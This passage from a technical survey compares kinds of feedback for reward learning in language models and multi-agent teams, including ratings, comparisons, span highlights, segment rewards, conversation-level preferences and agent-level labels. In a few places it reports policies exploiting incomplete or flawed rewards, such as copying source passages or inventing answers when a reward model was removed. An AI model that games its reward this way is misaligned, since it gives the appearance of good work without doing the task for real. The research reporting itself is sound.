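Ratings and comparisons disagreed on 59.4% of the pairs. They favoured opposite responses on only 14.2% of pairs, while on the remaining 45% of pairs one method gave a tie and the other a winner. Agreement was still low at 40.6%, since two unrelated sets of answers with the same proportions of ties and winners would agree on 33% of pairs.

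Different people did the rating and the comparing, so the disagreement could come from the people as much as from the question. Bansal and colleagues' figures suggest that it comes largely from the people. They measured how well a fourth person's comparisons matched the majority of three others, giving half a point when only one side said "equal", and found 62.7% agreement. By the same scoring, the table gives 63.1% agreement between ratings and comparisons, so people answering the same question disagreed about as much as ratings and comparisons did.

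The question type may still explain some of the disagreement. Combining three people's answers should remove some of the noise, so ratings and comparisons ought to have agreed more than a single person agrees with a majority. A cleaner test would have the same people rate and compare the same items, and repeat some questions to see how often people contradict themselves.

Ratings and comparisons favored opposite responses mostly when the two responses were similar in quality. In these cases, the ratings were closer together than when the two methods agreed, and people who compared the responses disagreed more with each other. Annotators' explanations suggest that they used different criteria when the responses were this close. In one case, people making a comparison preferred a dense response to one they found dull, while people rating the dense response alone marked it down for its density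 and for not following the instructions.

Ratings also produced more ties than comparisons did, 40.8% against 30.9%. About 80% of responses got a rating above 4, so most of the seven-point scale went largely unused.

To test how the type of feedback affects a system's outputs, Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons. They used ratings and comparisons from the language model GPT-3.5 because they had too few from humans. Each reward model then picked the best of 64 responses from a language model, without any policy training. People judged the chosen responses against those of a reference model, either by comparing or by rating them.

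| How people judged the results | Gain in win rate from ratings | Gain in win rate from comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| By comparing responses | 5.3 points | 11.2 points |
| By rating responses | 5.0 points | 4.3 points |

Comparisons appear to be much better training data when the evaluation uses only comparisons, but there is almost no difference when it uses ratings. Studies that train on several question types but evaluate with one of them may therefore favour that type.

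### Do people's choices fit summed reward or regret?

Knox and colleagues tested their regret model with human annotators in 2022. Crowd workers learned the rules of a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid, where a van earns $50 for reaching its destination, loses $50 for hitting a sheep and pays a small cost for each move. Each person then judged 40 to 50 pairs of short segments and could also answer "same" or "can't tell". The researchers removed all "can't tell" answers and everyone who had misunderstood the game, which left 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

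Because everyone had learned the same reward, the researchers could calculate what each model predicted. They measured the average cross-entropy loss on answers held out from fitting. The loss was 0.69 for even odds on every pair, 0.62 for the summed-reward model and 0.57 for the regret model. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of about 50%, 54% and 57% for the recorded answer. The regret model predicted people's answers better than the summed-reward model, but neither predicted individual choices well. Part of the remaining loss was unavoidable, since every "same" answer has a loss of at least 0.69 under any model.

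A more direct test used pairs of segments with the same difference in summed reward. People still tended to prefer the segment that left the van better placed for the rest of the episode, with a rank correlation of at least 0.3. A model based only on the rewards within a segment can't explain this preference.

Knox and colleagues then divided the preferences into sets of various sizes and learned a reward from each. With roughly 18 to 90 preferences per set, the regret model led to a near-optimal policy more often. With about 180 or more, both models always led to one, although the regret model's policies usually scored slightly higher. In this task, the regret model's main practical benefit was that people had to answer fewer questions.

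The researchers had collected some of the pairs specifically to help the summed-reward model, and without those pairs its policy did worse than random actions. But the experiment used a fixed dataset, a small grid and a reward with known features, so it doesn't show how regret would perform with a neural network trained online. Each of the van's moves also had only one possible outcome, so the experiment can't show whether people judge decisions or their results.

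Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found in 2025 that when the screen displayed each segment's summed reward or regret, people's choices closely matched the preference model based on that value. Displaying these values requires already knowing the reward, so this was only a proof of concept. Training people to use a given model also worked well on the original task. In a new domain, however, they no longer followed one of the two models, possibly because the work was too tiring. Rewording the question takes the least effort, but it had a significant effect only for some models in some settings.

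People may also change their answers because they know how the answers will be used. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments in which annotators who believed they were training a system sometimes overrode their own judgement to teach it a desired norm.

### Judging a team or one agent

Mu and colleagues defend agent-specific questions partly by arguing that judging a whole team overloads people, while judging one agent does not. They support this claim only with reasoning and a simulation that replaced many team judgements with coin flips. The human studies above can't confirm it, because their participants judged a single robot, vehicle or text.

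Those studies give some reason to doubt that showing annotators more always makes their answers worse. Groups of trajectories helped Hwang and colleagues' users, and extra context helped people judge Atari clips. But a group shows the same kind of behaviour several times, while the members of a team may do different things at once. Context could also matter for judging a single agent, since a robot that stops to let a teammate pass may look idle to someone who watches only that robot.

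Agent-specific questions also require more answers. One MAGPIE feedback session for three agents uses 900, compared with 300 team judgements. At 4 seconds each, in the middle of Christiano and colleagues' range, the agent-specific answers would take an hour and the team judgements 20 minutes. Each team judgement could therefore take up to three times as long as an agent-specific answer without using more human time overall. Agent-specific questions would be worth asking only if they were much easier to answer or revealed enough about individual agents to justify the extra work.

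Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2023) built *RLHF-Blender*, software for studying such trade-offs. Users can rate episodes with a slider, drag them into order, correct them or demonstrate better behaviour, and the program can store a timestamp with each answer. The researchers list mental effort among the likely influences on feedback quality, along with the type of question, the task, the stage of training and the annotator's knowledge, but warn that effort is hard to separate from the others.

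The same paper describes two earlier human studies. In one, 20 people taught a robot through several input channels in kitchen and sorting tasks. Their input improved its performance, but some channels were not intuitive, and people could become frustrated when the robot ignored them. In the other, which had 27 participants, it worked well to choose questions by how much their answers were expected to reduce uncertainty.

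Researchers could test the overload claim by showing people recordings of a team whose members' true contributions are known, and asking each person about both the whole team and each agent. The time per answer and the error rate would show which type of question makes better use of annotators' time.

### Language models as substitute annotators

Bansal and colleagues' study also allows a rough comparison between GPT-3.5 and human annotators. GPT-3.5's answers cost about 1.3 cents per comparison and 0.6 cents per rating, while human answers cost about 17 cents each. Its comparisons matched the majority of three people 60.5% of the time, while the fourth person's matched 62.7% of the time. With 500 pairs, this difference could be due to chance.

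This result is less impressive than it seems because a tie always earns at least half a point. An annotator who answered "equal" every time would score about 65%, higher than either the person or the language model. The ratings have a similar problem. GPT-3.5's ratings differed from the average of three people by 0.9 points, compared with 1.08 for a fourth person, but it gave most responses a 5 or a 6. Ratings near the middle of the commonly used range keep such differences small even if they are poor measures of quality.

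GPT-3.5's ties also mean something different from human ties. Bansal and colleagues had GPT-3.5 choose between the responses in each pair twice, once in each order, and recorded "equal" when its choice changed with the order. This happened for 47.1% of pairs, which they discarded when they trained the reward model.

Each language model gave both ratings and comparisons, so differences between annotators can't explain why the two kinds of feedback disagreed. GPT-3.5's ratings and comparisons disagreed on 58% of pairs, though they favoured opposite responses on only 9%. The overall disagreement rate for GPT-4, a stronger model, was 50%. Researchers who use a language model as the annotator therefore still need to choose the question type carefully.

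Hwang and colleagues had ChatGPT estimate the weight of each objective from a short description of what the user wanted, rather than answer comparisons on the user's behalf. The win rate was 0.600, higher than with 50 pairwise answers from people but lower than with 25 comparisons of groups of two. This method requires a list of objectives and a policy that can already follow any weighting of them.

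These results cover written responses and one set of household scenarios, with language models from 2023. They don't show how often a language model agrees with people about which robot moved better or which team member contributed more. In Bui and colleagues' StarCraft experiments, using answers from one small language model raised the team's win rate and using a smaller model lowered it, but win rate doesn't measure whether people would have given the same answers.

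## Evidence from training language models

A language model is a policy that generates one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so a response is a trajectory and a sentence or reasoning step is a segment. A conversation is a longer trajectory in which the user's replies come from the environment, and several models working on one task form a team. In the standard query, an annotator picks the better of two responses to the same prompt. The reward model then gives each new response a single score, which the policy receives at the last token.

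In most of the experiments below, annotators label text from an early version of the model, and the researchers then freeze the reward model and use it to score new responses from the policy. These experiments are not online in the sense of collecting new comparisons of the current model's outputs, either continuously or in rounds. They can show whether finer feedback produces a better reward, but not whether it helps annotators correct mistakes that appear later in training.

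### Marking errors inside a response

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, first tested finer rewards on toxic language. GPT-2 large, an early language model, completed prompts that tend to provoke toxic text, and an existing toxicity classifier supplied the reward. One policy received $1 - T(y)$ at the end, where $T(y)$ is the toxicity of the whole text. The other received a reward after each sentence $y_j$:

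$$r_j = T(y_1,\dots,y_{j-1}) - T(y_1,\dots,y_j).$$

These rewards add up to the toxicity before the first sentence minus the toxicity of the whole text. Both policies therefore had the same total reward, up to a constant, and only the timing of the rewards differed.

Average toxicity fell from 0.192 to 0.130 with the single reward and to 0.081 with sentence rewards. It also fell faster with sentence rewards, and the text stayed nearly as fluent as before training. Both improvements came from changing only the timing of the rewards. However, the same classifier supplied the reward and measured toxicity, so some of the gain could come from the model exploiting the classifier's errors.

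In the second experiment, human workers labelled answers that T5-large, another small model, had written from source passages. In one task they marked irrelevant or repetitive phrases, false or unverifiable sentences, and information missing from the answer as a whole. In the other, workers from the same group compared four answers to each question in pairs. Each task took about six minutes per question, and the reward models for both learned from about 2,800 questions, so the two kinds of feedback took roughly equal annotator time. One policy trained on the weighted scores of three reward models, one for each kind of error, and another trained on a single reward model fitted to the comparisons.

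On 200 test questions, people found fewer factual errors and irrelevant phrases in the first policy's answers. They judged its answers more complete in 19.5% of cases and less complete in 9.5%. But overall, they preferred the first policy's answer 61 times and the second's 49 times, with 90 ties, and a difference that small could easily be chance. Marking errors reduced those errors but didn't clearly produce answers that people liked more.

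The narrower questions may have helped as much as the finer detail. The reward model for overall quality predicted only 57.2% of preferences correctly. The one for completeness reached 70.9%, although it also scored whole answers and learned from pairs. Wu and colleagues derived those pairs from the marks for missing information. The experiment changed both the location of the feedback and the number of separate criteria, so it can't show how much each contributed.

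A set of detailed rewards can also be easier to exploit than a single reward if the set leaves something out. When Wu and colleagues removed the relevance model, answers became 76% longer because the policy copied large parts of the source passages. The completeness score nearly tripled, while the overlap with reference answers fell. Without the factuality model, the policy gave direct answers but often made them up.

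### Using marked passages to rewrite responses

In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), annotators highlighted passages they liked or disliked in 277 responses by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and gave reasons. The same model then rewrote the 1,303 disliked passages one at a time, and each rewrite formed a training pair with the version before it, giving 1,303 pairs.

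Highlighting added little work, probably because annotators had to read both long responses carefully either way. They took 455 seconds to mark and compare two responses, and 419 seconds to compare them without marking. They agreed moderately on which response was better but hardly at all on which passages to mark. CH-Wang and colleagues treat the variation in marking as information about different preferences, since annotators did not have to mark every fault.

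The researchers trained the policy directly on the pairs, without a reward model. They then had people compare the resulting models' responses and turned these judgements into Elo ratings, the scale used for chess players.

| Training pairs | Number of pairs | Elo from human judges |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 0 | 1383 |
| The annotator's choice between two responses | 277 | 1465 |
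| A response and its first rewrite | 277 | 1525 |
| A response and its final rewrite | 277 | 1612 |
| Successive rewrites, reduced sample | 277 | 1620 |
| Successive rewrites, all | 1,303 | 1634 |

The last method's 169-point lead over ordinary comparisons corresponds to winning about 73% of the time, although the 95% interval for the lead runs from 4 to 247 points. Pairing each whole response with its final rewrite was enough to produce almost all of the gain. Splitting the rewriting into steps added 22 points, which could be due to chance, and only 8 points when the number of pairs was the same. The highlights seem to have helped mainly by leading to better responses to learn from, not by showing the policy which passage to change.

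Even that may overstate the annotators' contribution. Nobody compared each rewrite with the version before it, so the program counted every change as an improvement. CH-Wang and colleagues also did not test rewriting guided by the model's own criticism, which would have shown how much the human marks contributed. Their rewrite-based policies started from a model fine-tuned on the final rewrites, but this probably matters little, because that model alone scored 1377, no better than the original.

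### Finer rewards from whole-response labels

A reward model can score parts of a response even if annotators have only compared whole responses. *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (Yin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) divides each response into short phrases. A new phrase starts wherever a language model's prediction of the next token is very uncertain, so words that predictably follow one another stay together. The reward model scores each phrase, and the Bradley-Terry formula compares the two responses' average scores. All the labels come from existing collections of whole-response preferences.

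Yin and colleagues trained separate reward models for whole responses, sentences, segments and tokens, and used each to train Phi3-mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters. A language model then compared Phi3-mini's responses with those of a reference model on the benchmarks AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard.

| Unit that receives a reward | AlpacaEval wins, adjusted for length (%) | AlpacaEval wins, unadjusted (%) | Average length (characters) | Arena-Hard wins (%) |
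|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 18.9 | 14.4 | 1,473 | 25.1 |
| Whole response | 27.1 | 29.1 | 2,164 | 31.3 |
| Sentence | 25.6 | 32.9 | 2,626 | 32.8 |
| Segment | 31.1 | 34.5 | 2,257 | 34.0 |
| Token | 27.8 | 26.5 | 1,940 | 27.2 |

Sentence rewards appear to beat whole-response rewards, but not after adjusting for length. The policy trained on sentence rewards had learned to write longer responses, which judges tend to favour. Token rewards avoided this but did worse on Arena-Hard. A token may be only a fragment of a word, and its value often depends on what comes next. But on two other starting models, token rewards beat whole-response rewards on both benchmarks. Segment rewards did best on all three models, ahead of whole-response rewards by 4 to 7 percentage points on the length-adjusted measure.

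This gain apparently came about because the policy learned more from rewards spread over the text, as in Wu and colleagues' toxicity experiment. When Yin and colleagues gave the policy only the average of the segment reward model's scores, at the end of the response, the adjusted win rate was 27.2%, almost the same as with an ordinary reward model. This suggests that the segment reward model did not judge responses any better.

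The benefit also depended on adjusting the scale of the rewards for each position in the response. Without any such adjustment, the segment method's win rate was 19.6%, barely above the starting model's. Using a whole-response reward model to score partial responses gave an even lower win rate of 14.4%. Finer rewards can therefore make results worse when the reward model or the scale doesn't suit them.

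*Sentence-level Reward Model can Generalize Better for Aligning LLM from Human Preference* (2025) does report a more accurate reward model. The model learns how much weight to give each sentence's score in the total, again from whole-response labels. It beat a response-level model by an average of 2.7% on RewardBench, which tests whether reward models score the better response higher. RewardBench measures something different from Yin and colleagues' win rates, and a model that ranks finished responses well may still give a poor training signal.

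There is also a mathematical argument against finer rewards. *Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (2025) proves that a reward for the whole response is enough for an unbiased estimate of the token-level policy gradient. Unbiased updates are right on average, but each one can still be very noisy, so the proof is compatible with Yin and colleagues' results if segment rewards help by reducing noise.

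### Labels for reasoning steps

Annotators can label each step of a model's solution instead of only the final answer. Yin and colleagues point out that this usually means paying people to check every step, and that a single step of a summary or a chat often has no clear standard of correctness. *MT-RewardTree* (2025), a paper on machine translation, also describes reward models for individual steps as harder to obtain and deploy than those for outcomes.

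The strongest theoretical reason to accept this drawback is the two-step example by Chen and colleagues, where learning from outcomes alone can take exponentially more episodes. This holds even when the transition probabilities are known, so the problem may also arise with language models, where the effect of each token on the text is known.

Learning from outcomes is simpler when transitions are predictable. If each action leads to exactly one next state, the reward for a step equals the Q-value of the action minus the value of the next state. The learner can then fit its value function directly to the outcomes, without a separate reward model. This applies to a model reasoning alone, but not to a conversation, where the user's reply is uncertain.

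### Single turns and whole conversations

An annotator who sees only one turn may prefer a chatbot that answers immediately to one that asks a clarifying question, even if the question leads to a better answer. In *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested whether judging whole conversations avoids this problem. They trained T5 models to teach a simulated student, using preferences from Gemini Ultra, a much larger language model.

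Gemini Ultra gave single-turn feedback by comparing two replies at the same point in a lesson and judging their likely effect on the rest of it. It gave conversation-level feedback by comparing two complete lessons. The researchers fitted a reward model to each kind of feedback and trained a policy with each reward model. When Gemini Ultra compared the resulting lessons, the conversation-level policy won 55% of the time with a 770-million-parameter model and 82% with a 3-billion-parameter model.

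Single-turn feedback had a problem beyond the annotator's difficulty in predicting the rest of the lesson. In another single-turn baseline, a program continued the lesson from each reply before asking which reply was better. The conversation-level policy still won 59% of the time, according to a smaller judge, Flan-T5 XL. Shani and colleagues suggest that the labels went out of date because they measured how good a reply was if the old policy continued the lesson, and training changed that policy.

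Bansal and colleagues found that an evaluation can favour the type of feedback it resembles, and here the judge answered the same question as the conversation-level annotator. Using the same question is reasonable if the goal is a good lesson. However, the result also depended on which model was the judge. With Flan-T5 XL as the judge, the single-turn policy beat the starting model 84% of the time and the conversation-level policy beat it 79% of the time, although the conversation-level policy won when the two were compared directly.

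The largest gains came from changing the algorithm as well. Shani and colleagues' method replaces the reward model with one that directly predicts which of two conversations the annotator would prefer. It beat single-turn RLHF 72% of the time with the smaller T5 model and 95% with the larger. In a simulated car sale, where the true reward was the price, the method averaged 58.6 when it learned from comparisons, while training on the price itself averaged 58.4. Training with a standard reward model fitted to the comparisons averaged 53.2. Conversation-level comparisons contained enough information to match the true reward, but the standard reward model lost some of it.

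Large human preference datasets still mostly avoid the cost of having people judge whole conversations. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) had over 6,400 contributing annotators but collected judgments of only the assistant's last turn. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025) describes collecting pairwise preferences over long conversations as often impractical. Its method trains in rounds on logged conversations and scores new replies without continuing the conversation.

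Whole-conversation feedback also doesn't show which turns mattered. *Note2Chat* (2026) trains a model to interview patients. The program generates 15 dialogues for each patient, scores them against the patient's medical notes and forms 11,403 preference pairs. The researchers found this signal too coarse to identify and correct individual bad turns, so they recast the interview as a series of single-turn problems. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) makes the same criticism of whole-trajectory comparisons for models that use tools. These criticisms are consistent with Shani and colleagues' results, since a comparison can identify the better conversation without showing why it was better.

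### Teams of language models

*Improving LLM Collaboration via Multi-Agent Preference Learning*, from September 2026, applies trajectory-level comparisons to pairs of models. Each pair writes complementary summaries, writes parts of a program, divides up calls to software tools, or plans a trip. The models have between 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, and each is given only its own part of the conversation.

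The annotator is a program with a hand-written reward. For the programming task, it gives points for valid code and passed tests, plus a bonus if one model's main function makes real use of the other's helper function. It adds up the points for each of two joint trajectories, labels the one with the higher total as preferred, and discards ties. One trajectory comes from the current team. After the first round, the other comes from a comparator, which can be an earlier version of the team or a different model.

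A reward model learns from these answers to predict the return of new joint trajectories. For each task, the team produces four trajectories, and the program subtracts their average predicted return from each trajectory's predicted return. If the predicted returns are 3, 2, 2 and 1, the first trajectory gets a score of +1 and the last gets −1. Every model in the team trains on the same score, so a positive score reinforces an idle model along with the partner that did all the work. Only repeated trials can separate their contributions, because helpful behaviour should appear more often in trajectories with high scores.

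The table gives average results over five runs. Training on the true reward with the same kind of algorithm provides a benchmark for the learned reward.

| Training | Summaries (score) | Programming (tests passed, %) | Tool calls (correct, %) | Trips (valid plans, %) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.9 | 50.0 | 12.8 | 66.2 |
| 80 comparisons collected in advance | 70.9 | 46.4 | 7.5 | 63.6 |
| 80 comparisons collected in four rounds | 76.0 | 59.7 | 14.8 | 69.8 |
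| Rounds, with less weight on older comparisons | 86.3 | 61.0 | 22.7 | 70.5 |
| True reward | 93.5 | 71.3 | 43.8 | 76.2 |

On summaries and trips, the best preference-trained teams came fairly close to teams trained on the true reward, but they made only about half as many correct tool calls. On tool calls, a single untrained model about as large as a whole team did better than both, at 47.5%, though it made more calls than each team member. The test sets for programming, tool calls and trips had only 16, 40 and 22 tasks, so differences of a few points mean little.

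The study also compared the trained teams with single models trained on preferences and with untrained models that could communicate. None of these baselines used comparisons of individual agents, so the experiments don't show whether such comparisons would assign credit better. A test with three models suggests credit assignment could be a problem. Adding a third model raised the untrained team's tool-call accuracy from 12.8% to 17.5%, but lowered the trained team's from 22.7% to 18.4%. The study attributes the drop to harder credit assignment and the longer text the reward model had to process. On the trip tasks, where each model had its own role, the trained team of three did slightly better than the team of two.

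The annotation also gives the learner information that a person who only picks winners would not provide. From every 20 comparisons, the program keeps the four whose winning trajectories have the highest true returns. The researchers acknowledge that the true reward may be unavailable in practice and suggest selecting comparisons with a learned reward or another measure instead.

### New comparisons in rounds

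The second and third rows of the table compare offline and online collection with the same budget of 80 comparisons, of which each method kept 16. Online collection, done in rounds, gave better results on all four tasks. Offline collection, done in advance, made the team perform worse than it did with no training on every task except summaries. The 13-point advantage of online collection on the programming task is about two problems out of 16, but its direction agrees with Wolf and colleagues' finding that new comparisons reduced overoptimisation in a single model.

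The programming task also showed a limit of offline data. However many comparisons the researchers collected in advance, training ended at a local optimum where one model wrote everything and the other did nothing. The untrained models rarely cooperated, so the annotator had few examples of cooperation to prefer. Comparing individual agents on the same data would probably not have helped much, for the same reason. When the researchers collected comparisons in rounds, later rounds included the team's first improvements.

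But new data is less useful when the policy producing it has gotten worse. The study also trained teams directly on the comparisons, without a reward model. On the programming task, collecting comparisons in rounds raised this method's result from 23.0% to 58.5%. On the trip-planning task, the result fell from 46.8% to 43.2%, and both figures were well below the untrained team's 66.2%. The policies had deteriorated midway through training, so later rounds compared worse plans.

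Using a stronger model as the comparator did not reliably fix this either. When the comparator was four times as large as each team member, the summary score of teams trained with a reward model fell from 86.3 to 66.5. The small models could not necessarily imitate the larger model's summaries, even though those may have been better. Comparisons among outputs the team could produce were more useful.

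## Experiments that combine feedback types

No single type of feedback fully determines the reward, so combining types should reveal more about it than using one alone. Few experiments can show whether combining them also leads to better policies, because most change something else at the same time.

### What a fair test requires

Suppose a designer can collect only 1,000 human comparisons of a team's behavior. A fair test would train one policy on 1,000 trajectory-level comparisons, another on 1,000 agent-level comparisons and a third on 500 of each. All three would use the same reward network, policy algorithm and amount of experience in the environment.

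Researchers more often add a second type of feedback to the first, which gives the mixture a larger labelling budget. More labels usually help even if they are all of one type. If a reward model's error shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$, doubling the number of labels cuts the error by 29%, so a mixture with twice the labels would show that gain even if combining the two types had no benefit of its own. The larger budget is fair only when the extra labels take almost no extra time, as in CH-Wang and colleagues' study, where highlighting passages added about half a minute to a seven-minute comparison.

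The mixture should also beat the best single type, not just the average across types. If one type leads to a success rate of 90% and another to 30%, a mixture that reaches 70% beats their average of 60%, but the designer would do better to use only the first type. A mixture that matches the best type is still useful when nobody knows in advance which type is best.

Part of the best single type's lead is also due to luck. If six types were equally good, the highest of their measured averages would be about 1.3 standard errors too high, so a mixture of equal quality would seem slightly worse than the best type. Experimenters can avoid this by choosing the best type in one set of runs and comparing it with the mixture in another.

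### Comparing teams and ranking their members

DPM, which Kang and colleagues presented at a workshop in July 2024, combines trajectory-level comparisons with comparisons of the agents' contributions. It uses a language model to gather preferences and is designed to turn a sparse reward, such as a win at the end of a fight, into a reward for each agent at every step. The tasks come from the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), the predecessor of the SMACv2 benchmark that Bui and colleagues used.

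The agent-level questions are very detailed. According to Kou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Multi-Agent Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning with Agent-aware Direct Preference Optimization*, the language model GPT-4o ranks the agents' actions at every step of a segment. For two segments of $T$ steps and a team of $N$ agents, they count

$$2T \binom{N}{2}$$

pairwise agent labels. With 50 steps and five agents, that is 1,000 labels for each trajectory-level answer. Counting each ranking as one answer reduces the number to 100, but a person who took only 4 seconds per ranking would still need almost seven minutes for each pair of segments. GPT-4o also needs a detailed written description of every environment.

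DPM's abstract reports significant performance improvements over baselines in SMAC. It gives no figures and does not mention how the two losses are combined or any runs that leave out one type of feedback. Beating a baseline trained only on trajectory-level comparisons would not show that mixing feedback types helps, because DPM's agent-level labels could outnumber the baseline's labels by 100 to one or more.

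The mixture could plausibly help when rewards are sparse, because rankings of agents could provide a training signal before a team's first win. Even if the team loses every fight early in training, the annotator can still see that one unit attacked the enemy while another stood idle.

The rankings would not solve every credit assignment problem, though, because they only compare agents within a step, and trajectory-level comparisons only compare whole trajectories. Neither shows which step mattered most. For example, adding 1 to every agent's reward at one step and subtracting 1 at another changes neither the rankings nor either trajectory's return. Only the form of the reward model, or other trajectories that contain just one of those steps, can rule out such a shift.

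The abstract makes no claim about convergence or local optima either, and a higher average score would not prove that training converges or avoids local optima. In the earlier game, where both choosing A scores 10 and both choosing B scores 5, ranking two equal contributors can't show which outcome is better. If the number of answers is fixed, every answer used for rankings in that game would be wasted.

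Mu and colleagues object to comparing agents with different roles, and their objection would also apply to DPM's rankings. Kou and colleagues avoid such comparisons by asking about the same agent in two segments.

### Team and agent labels without a reward for the policy

Kou and colleagues' method, AMADPO, addresses cases where an agent's performance doesn't match its team's result, such as when a good player is on a losing team.

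The researchers created such cases deliberately. They trained many StarCraft policies, sorted them into poor, medium and good, and gave the members of one team policies of different quality. In one example, two teams each consist of two units of one type (stalkers) and three of another (zealots):

| | Stalker 1 | Stalker 2 | Zealot 1 | Zealot 2 | Zealot 3 | Team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy in segment 0 | Medium | Poor | Medium | Medium | Poor | |
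| Policy in segment 1 | Poor | Medium | Poor | Poor | Medium | |
| Preferred segment | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A program produced all the labels. The team label depends on the true reward, while each agent label depends only on which policy controlled the agent. An agent with a medium policy therefore gets the better label even if it played badly in that segment. Human annotators, who see only the behaviour, could not label agents this way.

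AMADPO first fits a network that scores each agent's observations and actions. The team's score in a segment combines its members' scores, and the Bradley-Terry formula turns score differences into probabilities for both kinds of answer. The network minimises

$$L = L_{\text{team}} + \lambda L_{\text{agent}},$$

where each term is the usual cross-entropy loss and $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1. The agent term is a sum over all the agents, so with a team of five, $\lambda = 0.2$ gives the two kinds of label roughly equal weight.

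This network has the form of a reward model, but no policy trains on its scores as rewards. The program uses it to predict team labels for 3,000 unlabelled pairs of segments, and to decide how much each agent's behaviour should count. The policies then learn directly from the pairs by minimising

$$-\log \frac{e^{-D^+}}{e^{-D^+} + \lambda_p e^{-D^-}}, \qquad D = \sum_i \omega_i d_i,$$

where $d_i$ measures how far agent $i$'s policy is from its behaviour in a segment, $D^+$ is the weighted sum for the preferred segment and $D^-$ the sum for the other. The constant $\lambda_p$ controls how strongly the policies move away from the losing segment.

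The weights $\omega_i$ come from the agents' scores. If three agents in the preferred segment have scores of 2, 1 and 0, their weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the best agent's behaviour has the most influence. For the losing segment, the program reverses the order, giving the worst agent 0.67 and the best 0.09, so the policies mainly move away from what the worst agent did.

The formula gives every agent in the losing segment a positive weight, so each agent's policy always moves away from its behaviour there. The agent labels reduce a good agent's weight from a third, its value under equal weighting, to 0.09. This protects good behaviour on a losing team but never reinforces it, which is a weaker effect than the one Kou and colleagues describe, learning from good agents in both segments.

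The labels also don't fully determine the weights. The weights rank different agents within one segment, but the labels compare each agent only with itself across segments, so adding a constant to all of one agent's scores would not contradict any label. Suppose a stalker and a zealot should both score 0, but the network scores zealots 1 too high. Its predicted answer to every comparison of agents or teams would stay the same, because each segment contains the same units, but the zealot's weight would rise from 0.5 to 0.73. Scoring all agents with one network reduces this problem when the agents are alike, but much less when they are different units.

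Even with agent labels, the results depended on the architecture. Two simpler networks gave above-average weights to many agents that played poorly. Two Transformers did better, and the best was MAPT, which divides credit between steps and agents.

### How much of the gain comes from the labels

AMADPO was tested on twelve StarCraft maps with two datasets each, one of low and one of medium quality. Each dataset has 500 labelled pairs, which for a team of five means 500 team labels and 2,500 agent labels. The table averages the published returns, each from five seeds, over the twelve maps. ICQ is a standard offline algorithm for teams, and CPL (contrastive preference learning) fits policies directly to preferences.

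| Method | Labels | Policy learner | Low quality | Medium quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the data | None | Imitation | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| MAPT reward model | Team and agent | ICQ | 4.4 | 4.8 |
| CPL | Apparently team only | Direct | 6.2 | 8.1 |
| AMADPO | Team and agent | Direct, with agent weights | 7.9 | 11.3 |
| True reward | None needed | ICQ | 6.8 | 10.9 |

The second and fourth rows use the same mixture of label types and the same network architecture, but AMADPO's average return is about twice as high as ICQ's, so the difference comes from the policy learner. With ICQ, the mixture did worse on average than copying the data. AMADPO also beat ICQ with the true reward on 19 of the 24 datasets. No set of preference labels contains more information about the task than the true reward, so AMADPO's better results on those datasets must come from how it learns.

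CPL is closer to a single-type baseline, because it also learns directly from preferences. AMADPO beat it on 21 of 24 datasets, losing on both datasets from a map with three kinds of unit and on one from a map where three units face five. But AMADPO also used a different measure of distance and agent weights, and if CPL had only team labels, AMADPO had six times as many labels for a team of five.

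Kou and colleagues don't report a run with $\lambda$ set to 0, which would have removed the agent labels and left the rest of the method unchanged. They also don't report a run with only agent labels, so their results don't show whether the mixture works better than either type alone.

The closest evidence is a test of the reversed weights on four datasets, where returns averaged 9.1 with the reversal and 6.6 without it. CPL also averaged 6.6 on them. If these figures are correct, agent labels help only when the program uses them to protect good players on losing teams. But the four returns without the reversal appear again, with two of them swapped, in a separate test of the distance measure. Two unrelated changes are unlikely to give the same four averages, so at least one of the tables probably contains an error. The main results also list identical scores for copying the data on two maps,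 at both quality levels.

### Six types of feedback for one learner

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz et al., 2025) is the broadest test of combining feedback types for a single learner. It simulates six types of feedback in ten environments. Six involve a simulated body that runs, hops or swims, one is a robot-arm task, and three are driving tasks.

The researchers trained expert policies on the true reward and saved 20 versions of them during training. Segments of up to 50 steps from these versions show behaviour ranging from clumsy to skilled. A program then produced 10,000 items of each type of feedback.

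| Type | How the program produced it | What the reward model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | Put the segment's return into one of ten equal intervals | To predict the rating |
| Comparison | Chose the segment with the higher return | To prefer that segment |
| Demonstration | Ran the best expert from a saved starting state | To prefer the expert's behaviour to random behaviour |
| Correction | Ran the best expert from the segment's own starting state, and kept the result if it was better | To prefer the correction to the original |
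| Description | Grouped similar steps into clusters and averaged the true reward in each | To predict the average reward |
| Descriptive preference | Compared the average rewards of two random clusters | To prefer the better cluster |

The feedback was error-free except in the tests with noise. The researchers trained each reward model on a fixed dataset and froze it before using it to train a policy, so the study doesn't test how mixtures of feedback types work online.

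Descriptions and descriptive preferences generally led to the best policies, though demonstrations did best on the swimming task. Across the environments, another feedback type matched or beat comparisons, the usual choice. In three environments, some types produced policies as good as the experts, but the policies for the swimmer and a four-legged body were much worse than those trained on the true reward.

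Comparisons did poorly in these results, but the feedback types were matched by number of items, not by amount of information. A comparison gives at most one bit about up to 100 steps. A description gives the average true reward for a cluster of similar steps, which is very nearly the function the reward model has to learn. The 10,000 segments contain up to 500,000 steps, so if the clusters covered all of them, each cluster would contain about 50 steps on average. To provide a description, a person would have to look at a group of similar moments and put a precise number on their value. Metz and colleagues acknowledge that descriptions would be hard to collect in practice.

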